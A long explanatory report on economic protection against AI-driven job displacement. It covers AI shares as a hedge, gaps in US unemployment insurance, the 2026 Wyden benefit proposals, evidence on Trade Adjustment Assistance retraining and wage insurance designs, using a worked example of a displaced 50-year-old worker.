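People who buy AI shares may already be paying extra for the protection they offer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an economy in which a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the fraction that goes to ordinary households, leaving them 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, so households want the shares as protection and bid up the price. If the yearly chance of the leap is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs.

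The model's equations also imply that after the leap, investors would pay only about 19.5 times dividends for AI shares, since less of the economy would be left for AI to take over. The price would still rise to about 2.4 times its old level, so the 50-year-old would need around $171,000 of shares to gain $239,000. In every year without a leap, those shares would pay about $6,400 less in dividends than the same money in other shares, which is roughly three times what the extra protection would be worth on average.

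Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents generated the paper itself. Chen reports that the paper is largely free of errors but flags a few, including a proposition that holds only if AI cannot cause human extinction. Because the model assumes that AI shares gain when households lose, it is mainly useful for showing how the hedge works. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This fits the idea that investors pay a premium for protection, but it partly reflects growth in the companies' earnings.

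Public shares also offer only some of the gains from AI. Founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet will own much of the wealth that AI creates, and in Chen's model the premium on public AI shares would largely vanish if households could buy these private stakes too. Competition could also move the gains elsewhere. A commenter on Hanson's post found that four leading AI funds had all lagged the market, and suggested that companies using AI might profit more than those making it. Another argued that if machines made labor and equipment almost free, the income would go to the owners of land and natural resources. Hanson's broad mix of shares, bonds and real estate suits this uncertainty better than AI shares do, although it would gain less if AI companies did profit most.

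When shares rise could matter as much as how much they eventually gain. If layoffs raise profits and share prices, the hedge works from the start. An imagined history in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* begins this way, with the stock market rising while wage growth collapses. Axios similarly argues that lower labor costs could help companies earn enough to justify their high valuations.

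Shares could instead fall while people are losing their jobs. The Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz expects an AI bubble to burst and workers to bear the cost of displacement (Gioino 2026, Fortune). The working paper *Modeling ghost GDP* traces how AI job losses could spread through household debt and corporate credit to shares and pensions, and estimates that $15 trillion to $72 trillion of American wealth is at risk, depending on the scenario. An investor's post, *I’m analyzing what happens to the US economy in the short-term*, predicts market turmoil like the pandemic's, followed by a recovery.

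A recovery doesn't help people who have already sold. Patrick Adams, who studies American tax returns, said in Rational Reminder's *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors* that he finds high-income households tend to sell shares during crashes, partly because their incomes fall at the same time. Suppose the 50-year-old holds $119,500 of AI shares, loses the job after the price has dropped 40%, and sells $30,000 of shares to get through six months without pay. If the price later rises to three times its original level, the worker will have gained about $119,000, including the money from the sale, which is half of what the hedge was supposed to provide.

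Employees of AI companies may not be able to hedge their incomes with shares in their own industry. Their salary, bonus and stock awards can all depend on the same boom (Fortune, 2026), so they could lose their jobs and savings in the same crash. Marginal Revolution half-seriously suggests that people who own a lot of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, take an MBA and prepare for a consulting career unrelated to AI. The job would then hedge the shares, and it would pay best if AI disappointed.

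## How well does unemployment insurance cover a lasting loss?

Most American employees have unemployment insurance (UI) because the law makes their employers pay for it. Compulsory coverage avoids the adverse selection that ruins private insurance against job loss. But Congress created UI in the 1930s to support people between jobs, and it doesn't compensate workers whose new job pays less.

### How the American system works

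Each state runs its own program within federal rules. Employers normally pay a federal tax of $42 a year per worker, mostly for administration, and a state tax that funds the benefits. States charge a firm more if many of its former workers have claimed benefits. This discourages layoffs, but it also gives firms a reason to contest claims. *Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026) cites research showing that some firms deter workers from claiming by contesting claims.

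To qualify, a worker must have lost the job through no fault of their own, have worked enough over roughly the previous year, and keep looking for a new job. Washington State, for example, requires 680 hours of work, or 17 full-time weeks, and three job-search activities every week.

Many states set the replacement rate, meaning benefits as a share of earlier earnings, at about half. They also cap the weekly payment, and in some states the cap is so low that the replacement rate hardly matters. Florida pays at most $275 a week. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, but Massachusetts pays for up to 30, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12.

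The 50-year-old who earned $60,000 misses $30,000 in pay during six months without work. A state that replaces half of pay would cover $15,000 of that, and Florida would cover $3,300. Benefits end when the worker starts a new job at $40,000, and the lower pay costs another $239,000 over the next 15 years. UI therefore covers about 6% of the whole loss in the first state and 1% in Florida. In scenario (a), where pay recovers, the same $15,000 would cover half of the whole loss.

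### Who gets nothing

In 2025 about 1.9 million people drew regular state benefits in a typical week, about a quarter of the roughly 7.3 million the government counted as unemployed. Equitable Growth reports that claims have not kept pace with rising unemployment in 2026.

Some of the others have used up their benefits or quit their last job. New entrants, like the 23-year-old whom no firm hired, get nothing. The self-employed and gig workers usually aren't covered, because no employer pays the tax for them. People who have found full-time work at lower pay no longer count as unemployed. Some states pay partial benefits to people working short hours, but the 50-year-old's new full-time job at $769 a week doesn't qualify.

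Only about half of workers who do qualify claim benefits, according to McQuillan and Moore, although the average claimant in 2023 received more than $7,000. Equitable Growth cites a government figure from 2022 that almost three quarters of potentially eligible people had not applied, but that count seems to include many who had quit or would have failed the other eligibility tests.

To find out why, McQuillan and Moore worked with Washington's employment agency on an experiment with 50,000 people who had recently lost work and had not applied for benefits. Some received a letter explaining who qualifies and how to apply. Two months later, the letters had raised the share applying from about 1.6% to 3% and the share receiving benefits by 0.4 percentage points. The campaign cost $41,000, or $220 for each additional recipient, and those recipients collected $1.3 million.

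The agency also rejected a larger share of applicants who had received letters than of those who had not. If the letters had mainly reassured eligible people who doubted their chances, the rejection rate should have fallen. McQuillan and Moore conclude that the letters mostly spared people the trouble of working out how to apply. A version of the letter stressing that workers had earned their benefits drew extra applications mainly from higher-paid people, who seem more ashamed to claim. Its overall effect is statistically weak, but the message could matter if AI displaces office workers who have never dealt with a benefits agency.

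The letters cost little, but most of the gap remained. Many applicants also lost their benefits because they did not prove they were searching for work. In McQuillan and Moore's model, easing that requirement would help unemployed workers more than better information would.

State computer systems are another barrier. In spring 2020, Florida's claims website, which had cost about $78 million, crashed so often that the state gave out paper forms. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

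Congress considered replacing lost wages in full during the pandemic, but many states were running old software and could not quickly calculate a separate top-up for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits. Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated that 76% of eligible workers could then receive more in benefits than they had earned in wages.

### How generous should benefits be?

Economists usually approach this question with a rule that Martin Baily derived in 1978 and Raj Chetty generalized in 2006. It tells governments to raise benefits until the value of smoother spending equals the cost of the longer unemployment that higher benefits cause. In symbols,

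γ × Δc/c = ε / (1 − u)

Δc/c is the percentage gap between people's spending in work and out of work. γ is relative risk aversion, which Hendren also used to estimate what workers would pay for cover. ε is the percentage by which time out of work grows when benefits rise 1%, and u is the share of time people spend unemployed. If the left side is larger than the right, benefits are too low.

McQuillan and Moore cite a meta-analysis by Cohen and Ganong that puts ε at 0.34. With u at 5%, the right side is 0.36, so each extra dollar of benefits costs taxpayers about $1.36 because people stay unemployed a little longer. If spending drops 10% and γ is 2, the left side is 0.20, so an unemployed worker values that dollar at $1.20 and benefits are already too high. If γ is 4, the worker values it at $1.40 and benefits are too low. Economists disagree about γ, so the rule alone can't show whether benefits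 should rise or fall.

A permanent loss also makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a household spends $48,000 a year before a layoff, $36,000 during unemployment and $38,000 once the worker has a lower-paid job. Spending during unemployment is only 5% below spending in the new job, so the rule seems to call for low benefits. But the people paying for benefits are mostly those who kept their old jobs. Compared with them, the household spends 25% less while unemployed and 21% less after finding work. It needs the money almost as much in the new job, when UI pays nothing. If we apply the rule's logic to the whole career, some payments should continue after re-employment.

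Scarce jobs change the right side of the rule. Suppose 100 people are competing for 50 openings. If benefits lead ten of them to search less hard, others take the jobs and total employment hardly changes. Landais, Michaillat and Saez built this effect into the rule and concluded that benefits should usually be more generous in slumps. Kroft and Notowidigdo found in American data that benefits lengthen unemployment less when jobs are hard to find, and reached a similar conclusion.

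In scenario (c), though, the shortage of jobs would be permanent and fewer people would be working to pay for benefits. If people spent 30% of their time unemployed instead of 5%, the cost of an extra dollar of benefits would rise from $1.36 to $1.49, with ε still at 0.34.

### When benefits run out, and when they last longer

Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records of JPMorgan Chase customers to study spending before and after benefits end in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019). Spending fell about 6% when people lost their jobs, then by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When the benefits ran out, it dropped by another 12%. Recipients could have known the date months ahead but had saved little for it. Ganong and Noel estimate that extending benefits protects spending about four times as well as raising the weekly amount.

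Equitable Growth cites research on the downturns of 2001 and 2007–2009, when many recipients exhausted their unemployment benefits before finding work, even after Congress had extended them. Their households' income and spending then fell sharply unless they moved onto other programs, such as food assistance.

During the Great Recession, benefits lasted up to 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. Jesse Rothstein estimated in 2011 that the extensions had raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis used errors in early unemployment figures, which had given some states longer benefits than their true conditions warranted, to estimate the effect. They found that the extensions had added at most 0.3 points to unemployment.

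Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues reached a far more pessimistic conclusion by comparing neighboring counties on either side of state borders. They argued that longer benefits pushed up wages, so firms created fewer jobs, and they initially estimated that the extensions caused most of the persistent rise in unemployment. Boone, Dube and colleagues also compared border counties but found no significant effect, and their most precise estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.32 percentage points in the share of people with jobs. They trace much of the disagreement to the earlier study's employment data, which government statisticians partly estimate with models.

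Missouri provides better evidence for the skeptics. In 2011 it abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks. Johnston and Mas found that the average time out of work fell by about 0.3 weeks for each week of benefits cut, or roughly five weeks in total. They saw no sign that the people who found jobs sooner had crowded out others.

The pandemic produced a similar split. Ganong, Noel and colleagues found that the $600 weekly supplement and a later one of $300 greatly increased spending and only slightly slowed the return to work. In June 2021, about half the states ended the extra benefits early. Using bank data, Coombs, Dube and colleagues found that employment among affected recipients rose by 4.4 percentage points while the share receiving benefits fell by 35. These recipients lost an average of $278 a week in benefits and earned $14 more. Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, using the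 government's household survey, found a larger effect on how quickly unemployed people took jobs.

On balance, these studies suggest that long benefit extensions in a deep slump reduce employment, but probably not by much. Employers eventually started hiring again in each of these episodes, however, so none of the studies shows what two years of benefits would do for people whose occupation had disappeared.

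### Longer benefits abroad

Germany pays 60% of previous take-home pay, or 67% for parents, and a 50-year-old with a long enough record can claim for 15 months. Denmark pays up to 90% of earlier earnings for two years, capped at a little over 20,000 kroner (roughly $3,000) a month. Both countries would support the 50-year-old through a six-month job search more comfortably than most American states would. But displaced German men still earned 15% less after ten years, long after their benefits had ended. Belgium used to pay benefits with no time limit but began limiting them to two years in 2026.

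Longer benefits could reduce the lasting loss if people used the time to find better-paid work. Nekoei and Weber found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5%. For the 50-year-old, that would be $200 a year, or about $2,400 over 15 years after discounting. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender found that each extra month out of work lowered the new wage by about 0.8%. McQuillan and Moore detected no change in pay among people who received letters. Equitable Growth is more hopeful and cites studies in which UI helped low-income and less-educated workers find better jobs, but these gains would have to be very large to replace much of the $239,000 loss.

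### The 2026 proposals

In October 2026, four Democratic senators led by Ron Wyden released a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of a worker's pay in their best recent quarter. States could cap the payment, but at no less than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%.

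The draft also includes a jobseeker's allowance for people whom UI leaves out, such as gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). An earlier version of the plan, described in the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, set the allowance at $250 a week for 26 weeks and covered new entrants. On those terms, the 23-year-old who could not find a first job would receive up to $6,500.

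At the higher replacement rate, the 50-year-old would receive $865 a week, or $22,500 over six months. That is $7,500 more than in a state that replaces half of wages, and it raises the share of the total loss that UI covers from 6% to about 8%. The benefit would also exceed the $769 a week that the new job pays, so the worker would have little immediate reason to accept the job.

The draft's rules for part-time work create an odder incentive, because a worker could have a higher income working half-time than full-time in the same job. States would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit. Suppose the worker took the new job half-time, for $385 a week, and kept looking for full-time work. If the state ignored the first $288 and deducted the rest dollar for dollar, it would still pay $769. The worker's total income would be $1,154, the same as the old wage, for about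 29 weeks. Working full-time in the same job would bring in only $769, because the draft provides no benefits for a cut in pay alone.

Critics can fairly object to the cost. Raising the replacement rate from 50% to 75% increases benefits by half. If ε is 0.34, it would also lengthen spells of unemployment by about 15%, from 20 weeks to 23, for example, so each claim would cost about 70% more. The Washington experiment does not refute this objection, because the letters changed who claimed, not how much the state paid. Those who received letters did return to stable work slightly faster, but the search requirements probably explain much of that difference.

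Broader eligibility also brings a risk of fraud. The Government Accountability Office, a watchdog for Congress, estimated that fraudulent unemployment claims cost $100 billion to $135 billion during the pandemic, when emergency programs covered the self-employed and states often had no payroll record to check. Routine checks in calmer times should catch more fraud, but claims for a permanent allowance for people without employers can still be hard to check without payroll records.

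Another part of the draft, called Transition Wages, would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake's article mentions 26 extra weeks and, citing Roll Call, income support of up to two years. If it paid $865 a week, a worker would collect $67,500 over the last 18 months, but one who could have started the $40,000 job would give up $60,000 in wages to do so. Most of the program's value would therefore depend on whether the training raised later pay, and retraining programs for workers displaced by trade have had mixed results.

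Some supporters of better UI doubt that workers displaced by AI need a separate program. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that lawmakers could subsidize an occupation, such as radiology, that turns out not to need help. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would raise and extend benefits, standardize eligibility, and reduce employers' incentive to block claims. It cautions that it would be hard to define who qualifies for a separate AI program, and that the program could lapse whenever Congress had to renew it.

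The think tank Equitable Growth supports similar reforms but argues that even a repaired system would fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, because UI can't fix a mismatch between people's skills and the available jobs. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by AI* (2026) still argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss doesn't excuse failing to help workers now.

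Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats lacked a Senate majority. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. A bill would still need President Trump's signature.

Hertel-Fernandez's Solidarity Insurance proposal would let workers who lost a job choose between the state's fund and one run by a certified union or worker center. The state would transfer enough money to cover their benefits, and the union or center would also help them look for work. Many of the workers UI is supposed to protect don't claim it, and a union that knew the trade might well get more of them to do so. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

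The state would still pay for the benefits, so a fund for call-center workers would not go bankrupt if most of its members lost their jobs in the same year. The funds could also charge for additional services. A union might use that money to top up the pay of members who had to take worse jobs, but it would then have to keep people from waiting to join until they expected a pay cut.

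## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance achieve?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave income support and retraining to US workers who lost their jobs to international trade and were unlikely to get them back. It began in 1962 and stopped taking new workers in 2022. Transition Wages, the retraining allowance in the Wyden draft, would work in much the same way, so TAA's record is a good guide to what the allowance might achieve.

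### Sixty years of starts and stops

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) came from the United Steelworkers. In 1954 the union's president, David McDonald, asked a presidential commission on trade to back aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and the commission refused by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the proposal as a senator, and as president he included it in the 1962 law that prepared the way for lower tariffs. PPI, a think tank that favors renewing TAA, describes this as a bargain in which the country opened its markets and the government promised to help the people this hurt.

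Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved none of the 26 applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance filed in the program's first six years. Workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their layoff. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the program more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Applications dropped so far that one expert thought many workers believed the program had closed.

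Until 2009 TAA covered only people who made goods, so a software tester whose job moved abroad could not qualify. Congress added service workers that year, during the Great Recession, and in fiscal year 2010 the Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980. The expansion expired in early 2011, and Congress restored much of it that October.

Service workers lost their eligibility again in July 2021, according to USW's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a Labor Department fact sheet that the steelworkers' union posted online. A year later the department lost the power to certify anyone. Workers who still had their jobs on July 1, 2022, got nothing even if the department had already certified their plants. They included 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee. Petitions kept arriving, and by December 2024 the department held 995, covering about 150,000 workers, that the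 law barred it from investigating.

WITA (2024) reports that supporters tried a few times to renew the program, but neither the 2021–2022 Congress nor the next one passed a renewal. Supporters introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in March 2026. The Trump administration has proposed closing what remains of the program.

### How a worker got help

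Suppose the 50-year-old worked at a furniture factory that closed because it lost orders to imports. Within a year of the layoff, a group of at least three workers, their employer, a union or a state career center had to file a petition with the Labor Department. An investigator in Washington then checked whether the factory had lost sales to imports, moved production abroad, or done business with a firm that had. The investigator could demand confidential company records and usually decided within 60 days.

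A certification covered the whole plant, usually including everyone laid off between one year before the petition and two years after the decision. State officials got these workers' names from the employer and invited them to apply.

TAA then paid tuition for a course that the worker chose, typically about $7,500 a year. When unemployment insurance ended after 26 weeks, the program paid a weekly allowance of the same amount for another 26 weeks, and for a further 52 weeks (later 65) if the worker was training full-time. A tax credit covered 72.5% of health insurance premiums. TAA also paid most of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving, but these payments made up less than 0.1% of its spending. From 2002, workers aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive wage insurance, a temporary payment toward the difference in pay.

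In a state that replaces half of earlier pay, the 50-year-old could have collected $577 a week for two years, a total of $60,000. Unemployment insurance alone would have paid a quarter of that. But 18 extra months out of work would cost the worker $60,000 in wages, as with Transition Wages, and the TAA allowances would make up $45,000 of it. With 13 years left until retirement, the training would have to raise pay by about $1,400 a year to recover the other $15,000.

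### Who it reached

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimates that petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016. It reports that investigators approved 63% of those workers and turned down the rest, about three million.

Only about half of the workers who qualified for TAA received a significant service, according to *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012), which summarizes the largest official study of the program. More than 90% of these participants got the weekly allowance, but only about half got training that TAA paid for, so roughly one eligible worker in four retrained at the program's expense. The U.S. Department of Labor's *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* puts the share of participants who enrolled in training slightly higher, at 60%.

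These percentages leave out people who lost their jobs to trade and never had a petition filed for them. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

Workers also often waited months or years after a layoff for their first TAA service. In the official study, participation peaked in the third quarter after people claimed unemployment insurance, when the standard 26 weeks of benefits had run out. Workers who started training sooner had better results, though the study could not show that starting early was the cause.

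Leibenluft blames much of this on the fear of helping the wrong people. Officials tried so hard to keep out workers who were laid off for reasons other than trade that they also kept out many whom trade had plainly hurt.

### Two evaluations with opposite results

The two main studies of TAA's effect on earnings reach very different conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who were not eligible. Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones.

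| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers studied | Covered by petitions certified in 2005–2006 | About 300,000, from approved and denied petitions |
| Earnings data | Mainly two telephone surveys | Payroll records, 1990–2011 |
| Follow-up | Four years | Ten years |
| Effect on earnings | In year four, $3,300 lower or about the same | About $50,000 higher in total after ten years |

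Researchers matched participants with unemployed people from similar areas who had lost their jobs at about the same time and were similar in age, education, health, earlier pay, union membership and many other characteristics. Participants earned much less than their matches for two years, which the researchers expected because so many participants were in class. By the fourth year, their earnings had almost caught up. Their total income over the four years was still lower, even with the extra benefits. Leibenluft cites the study's estimate of a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

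Only 37% of participants who took occupational training and had a job in the fourth year were working in the field they had trained for. Younger participants caught up with their matches, but older ones did not. People who took the allowance without TAA-funded training earned less than their matches throughout, though officials had excused some of them from training because they were close to retirement.

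**The investigator study.** Hyman's method depends on the fact that the Labor Department assigned petitions mainly according to how busy each investigator was. Some investigators approved far more cases than others in the same industry, so two similar groups of workers could have different chances of getting help. The effect of approval is then

effect = (difference in average earnings) / (difference in approval rates)

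Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one 50%, and the lenient investigator's workers later earn $1,500 a year more on average. The choice of investigator determines approval for 30 in every 100 workers, so the whole difference in earnings comes from those 30. Approval therefore raises their earnings by an average of $1,500 / 0.30 = $5,000 a year.

Hyman found that approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. They then earned substantially more than denied workers, but the yearly advantage shrank to zero by the tenth year. About two thirds of the $50,000 total gain came from spending more time employed and one third from higher wages.

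### Why the results differ

The two studies compare different groups of people. Someone who found a good job in the second month after a layoff had little reason to enter TAA, but could easily have been in Schochet and colleagues' comparison group. Matching on age or past pay cannot remove this difference, because it arises after the layoff. Schochet and colleagues tested for it by comparing participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. That comparison produced the more favorable figure in the table, and by the last quarter people in TAA-funded training were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than their matches. Hyman avoids the problem by counting everyone whose petition the department approved, whether or not they took part.

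Timing mattered too, because about half of the trainees in the matching study finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while many of their matches had found work before it. The evaluators also suggested that four years was too short to see the full gains from training, but Hyman found the largest gains soon after training, so the third and fourth years should have been among those with the largest gains.

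Hyman's design is more credible because investigators did not choose petitions according to how employable the workers were. He found that workers assigned to strict and lenient investigators had similar earnings before the layoff. But his method mainly measures the effect of approval on borderline cases. Almost any investigator would have approved workers in industries that trade had obviously hurt, and TAA may have helped those workers more or less than it helped borderline ones.

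The size of his estimate also looks doubtful, though its direction is more trustworthy. If only half of approved workers took part, and the rest gained nothing, the benefit per participant would be about $100,000. Workers in the sample had earned an average of about $27,000 a year, so that would be more than three and a half years' pay. The average displaced man in Davis and von Wachter's study lost 1.7 years' pay over 20 years. TAA workers were hit harder than most, but $100,000 still seems too high.

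### Did the training cause the gains?

Approval brought both training and a longer allowance, so Hyman could not separate their effects directly. He credits the training because gains lasted in states where people trained for longer and faded where courses were short. He suspects that short courses taught skills that soon went out of demand. Yet D'Amico and Schochet found no link between length of training and later results, and states that offer long courses may differ in other ways. Training probably produced most of the gains, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that TAA as a whole raised earnings.

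Approval for Trade Adjustment Assistance also helped people leave declining places and industries. In counties with high unemployment, it made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Workers displaced in these counties gained almost twice as much from approval as those in counties with low unemployment.

Hyman estimated that workers who trained earned a return of almost 50% a year on the wages they gave up. The return to society was 17% if raising taxes did no harm to the economy, 9.1% if each tax dollar cost the economy another 25 cents, and zero if it cost another 75 cents.

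TAA also had a political purpose, which neither return includes. D'Amico and Schochet note that the program would have been worth its cost if it had made freer trade even modestly easier to enact. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the department had denied aid to more of the workers who applied.

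### The critics and the newer evidence

Critics of AI retraining often say that such programs have already failed. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past efforts did little for the workers they served and made technological change more costly for everyone else. They warn that new programs could leave millions of people idle. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Muhlhausen (2013) used the 2012 evaluation to argue that TAA gave overly generous benefits to a small fraction of laid-off workers.

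Much of the older research found that TAA did little for workers. Leibenluft describes a 1981 survey that concluded TAA had done little to reduce workers' losses, and a study of late-1980s participants that found no substantial gain from training in the first three years. In 2011 Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no evidence that TAA improved employment overall, though participants who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not.

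Hyman's study is the strongest evidence against the critics, because the earlier studies all relied on comparing similar people. It doesn't address the complaint that the program paid people to stay out of work. The 2012 evaluation partly supports that complaint, since people who took the allowance without training did worst. Training had better results in both studies.

More recent programs have trained people more effectively. Sector-based programs, as Leibenluft describes them, prepare people for particular industries where local employers are hiring. They teach job skills, offer practical help such as job placement, and involve the employers directly. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz and his co-authors reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mostly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations.

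Randomization makes these results more reliable than those of any TAA study. But the programs served low-wage workers and screened applicants. It is unclear whether they would do as much for a 50-year-old who used to earn $60,000 and may not pass the screening.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied more than 1.6 million training spells under the main federal workforce program. They compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. In the newer version of the paper, training raised the pay of people from highly AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. These workers gained mainly by moving to occupations less exposed to AI.

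An extra $12,000 a year would close more than half of the 50-year-old's pay gap. But the comparison has the same weakness as the 2012 evaluation, because people who choose to train may differ from those who only want help finding a job. Here the bias could exaggerate the gains, since the most determined workers may be the ones who sign up for a course. Few of the workers in the study are likely to have lost their jobs to AI, so it shows what training did while other employers were still hiring.

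### The European fund

The European Union's version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, began operating in 2007. National governments apply to it after large layoffs, so workers don't have to file petitions. The fund pays at least 60% of the cost of training, job-search help and grants for starting a business, and the government pays the rest. It also contributes to allowances for participants, but these can make up no more than 35% of the cost. The fund does not replace national unemployment benefits.

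The EU has gradually made it easier to qualify for the fund. A case usually needed at least 1,000 layoffs at first, but has needed only 200 since 2021. Those layoffs normally have to fall within four months at one company and its suppliers, or within six months at smaller firms in the same industry and region. Since 2021 the fund has also covered any major restructuring, and its rules mention automation and digitization. A government could therefore apply after AI-related layoffs without arguing that trade had caused them. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the fund to workers who are about to lose their jobs.

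The fund is small, however. It provided roughly €700 million for about 170,000 workers between 2007 and 2023, or around €4,000 each. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's yearly limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At the same cost per person, that would pay for about 7,000 workers a year in a union of 450 million people.

The fund has also been slow. The European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that approval took 41 weeks on average, and that about a third of the money went to income support that national governments would have paid anyway. There seems to be no study of the fund's effect on earnings with a design as strong as Hyman's, so it offers better lessons about administration than about retraining.

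### What the record predicts for AI

TAA's administrative failures would probably recur in an AI program built the same way. Someone would have to petition for the workers, and an official would have to decide whether AI had caused the layoffs, which could be harder to establish than a loss of sales to imports. The Century Foundation has proposed avoiding some of this by letting the Labor Department keep a list of occupations that automation has hit. A new program might also leave out many of the people who need it, as TAA did when it excluded service workers for 47 years. AI-exposed office work is mostly service work, and young people who have never been hired would not qualify under a program that requires a layoff.

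Retraining capacity is another constraint. When TAA certified 280,000 people in 2010, long waiting lists formed for courses. The McKinsey projection of 11 million workers changing occupations over ten years is about 1.1 million a year, roughly four times the number TAA certified in 2010. Even if only a quarter of them trained, as in TAA, they would number more than five times the 50,000 a year who entered TAA training in the mid-2000s.

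Smaller arrangements have sometimes adapted better. In the 1960s several unions and employers negotiated automation funds, which labor and management ran with outside experts. Leibenluft describes how the fund at the meatpacker Armour & Company did badly at first, until the people running it learned to combine relocation, retraining and existing government programs. The fund reduced the damage from the lost jobs but didn't undo it.

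The value of retraining depends heavily on age. If the 50-year-old trains for 18 months instead of taking the $40,000 job, society gives up $60,000 of work and pays about $11,000 in tuition. The allowance moves money from taxpayers to the worker, so it isn't an extra cost to society. To recover the $71,000 over the remaining 13 years, the training has to raise pay by about $6,700 a year, or 17%, which is within the range that sector-based programs have achieved. A 25-year-old with 38 years left to work after training would need a raise of only about $3,200 a year. This helps explain why younger TAA participants did better, and why Congress gave older workers the alternative of help returning to work quickly.

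Every gain in these studies also required an employer who was hiring. TAA workers did best when they moved to places and industries that trade had not damaged. In scenario (b), where AI lowers the value of particular occupations, undamaged places and industries would still exist, and good training could be worth its cost. In scenario (c), where demand for human labor falls overall, training would mostly determine who got the scarce jobs. Hyman did not measure whether TAA trainees took jobs that others would have filled. This displacement might hardly matter with 50,000 trainees a year, but with millions it could cancel much of the gain.

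Officials would also have to know which jobs will last. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs TAA participants trained for most often were computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Manning and Aguirre now count office clerks among the most vulnerable workers, and software can already do most of a transcriber's work.

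## Does wage insurance work?

Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job, whereas retraining tries to raise what the worker can earn. It comes closer than unemployment insurance to covering the 50-year-old's main loss, the lower pay in the new job. About 30,000 workers aged 50 or over received wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) between 2009 and 2021.

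### How the payment works

The basic formula is

yearly payment = s × (old pay − new pay)

where s is the subsidy rate. Nothing is due if the new job pays as much as the old one, and schemes usually add a time limit and a cap. The payment looks like a wage subsidy, but the Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program* explains that it counts as insurance because of its design as social insurance, as opposed to an income transfer.

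TAA paid half the gap between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total, and only to people whose new job paid $50,000 or less. The 50-year-old's pay fell by $20,000, so TAA would pay $10,000 a year and reach its cap after 12 months. That $10,000 is about 4% of the $239,000 the worker loses through lower pay. The table shows the share of the loss that other designs would cover for the same worker, with payments discounted at 3%.

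| Design | Total paid | Share of the $239,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap for two years, capped at $10,000 (TAA) | $10,000 | 4% |
| 50% of the gap in year one and 30% in year two, no cap (Germany's rates) | $16,000 | 6% |
| Half the gap for two years, no cap | $20,000 | 8% |
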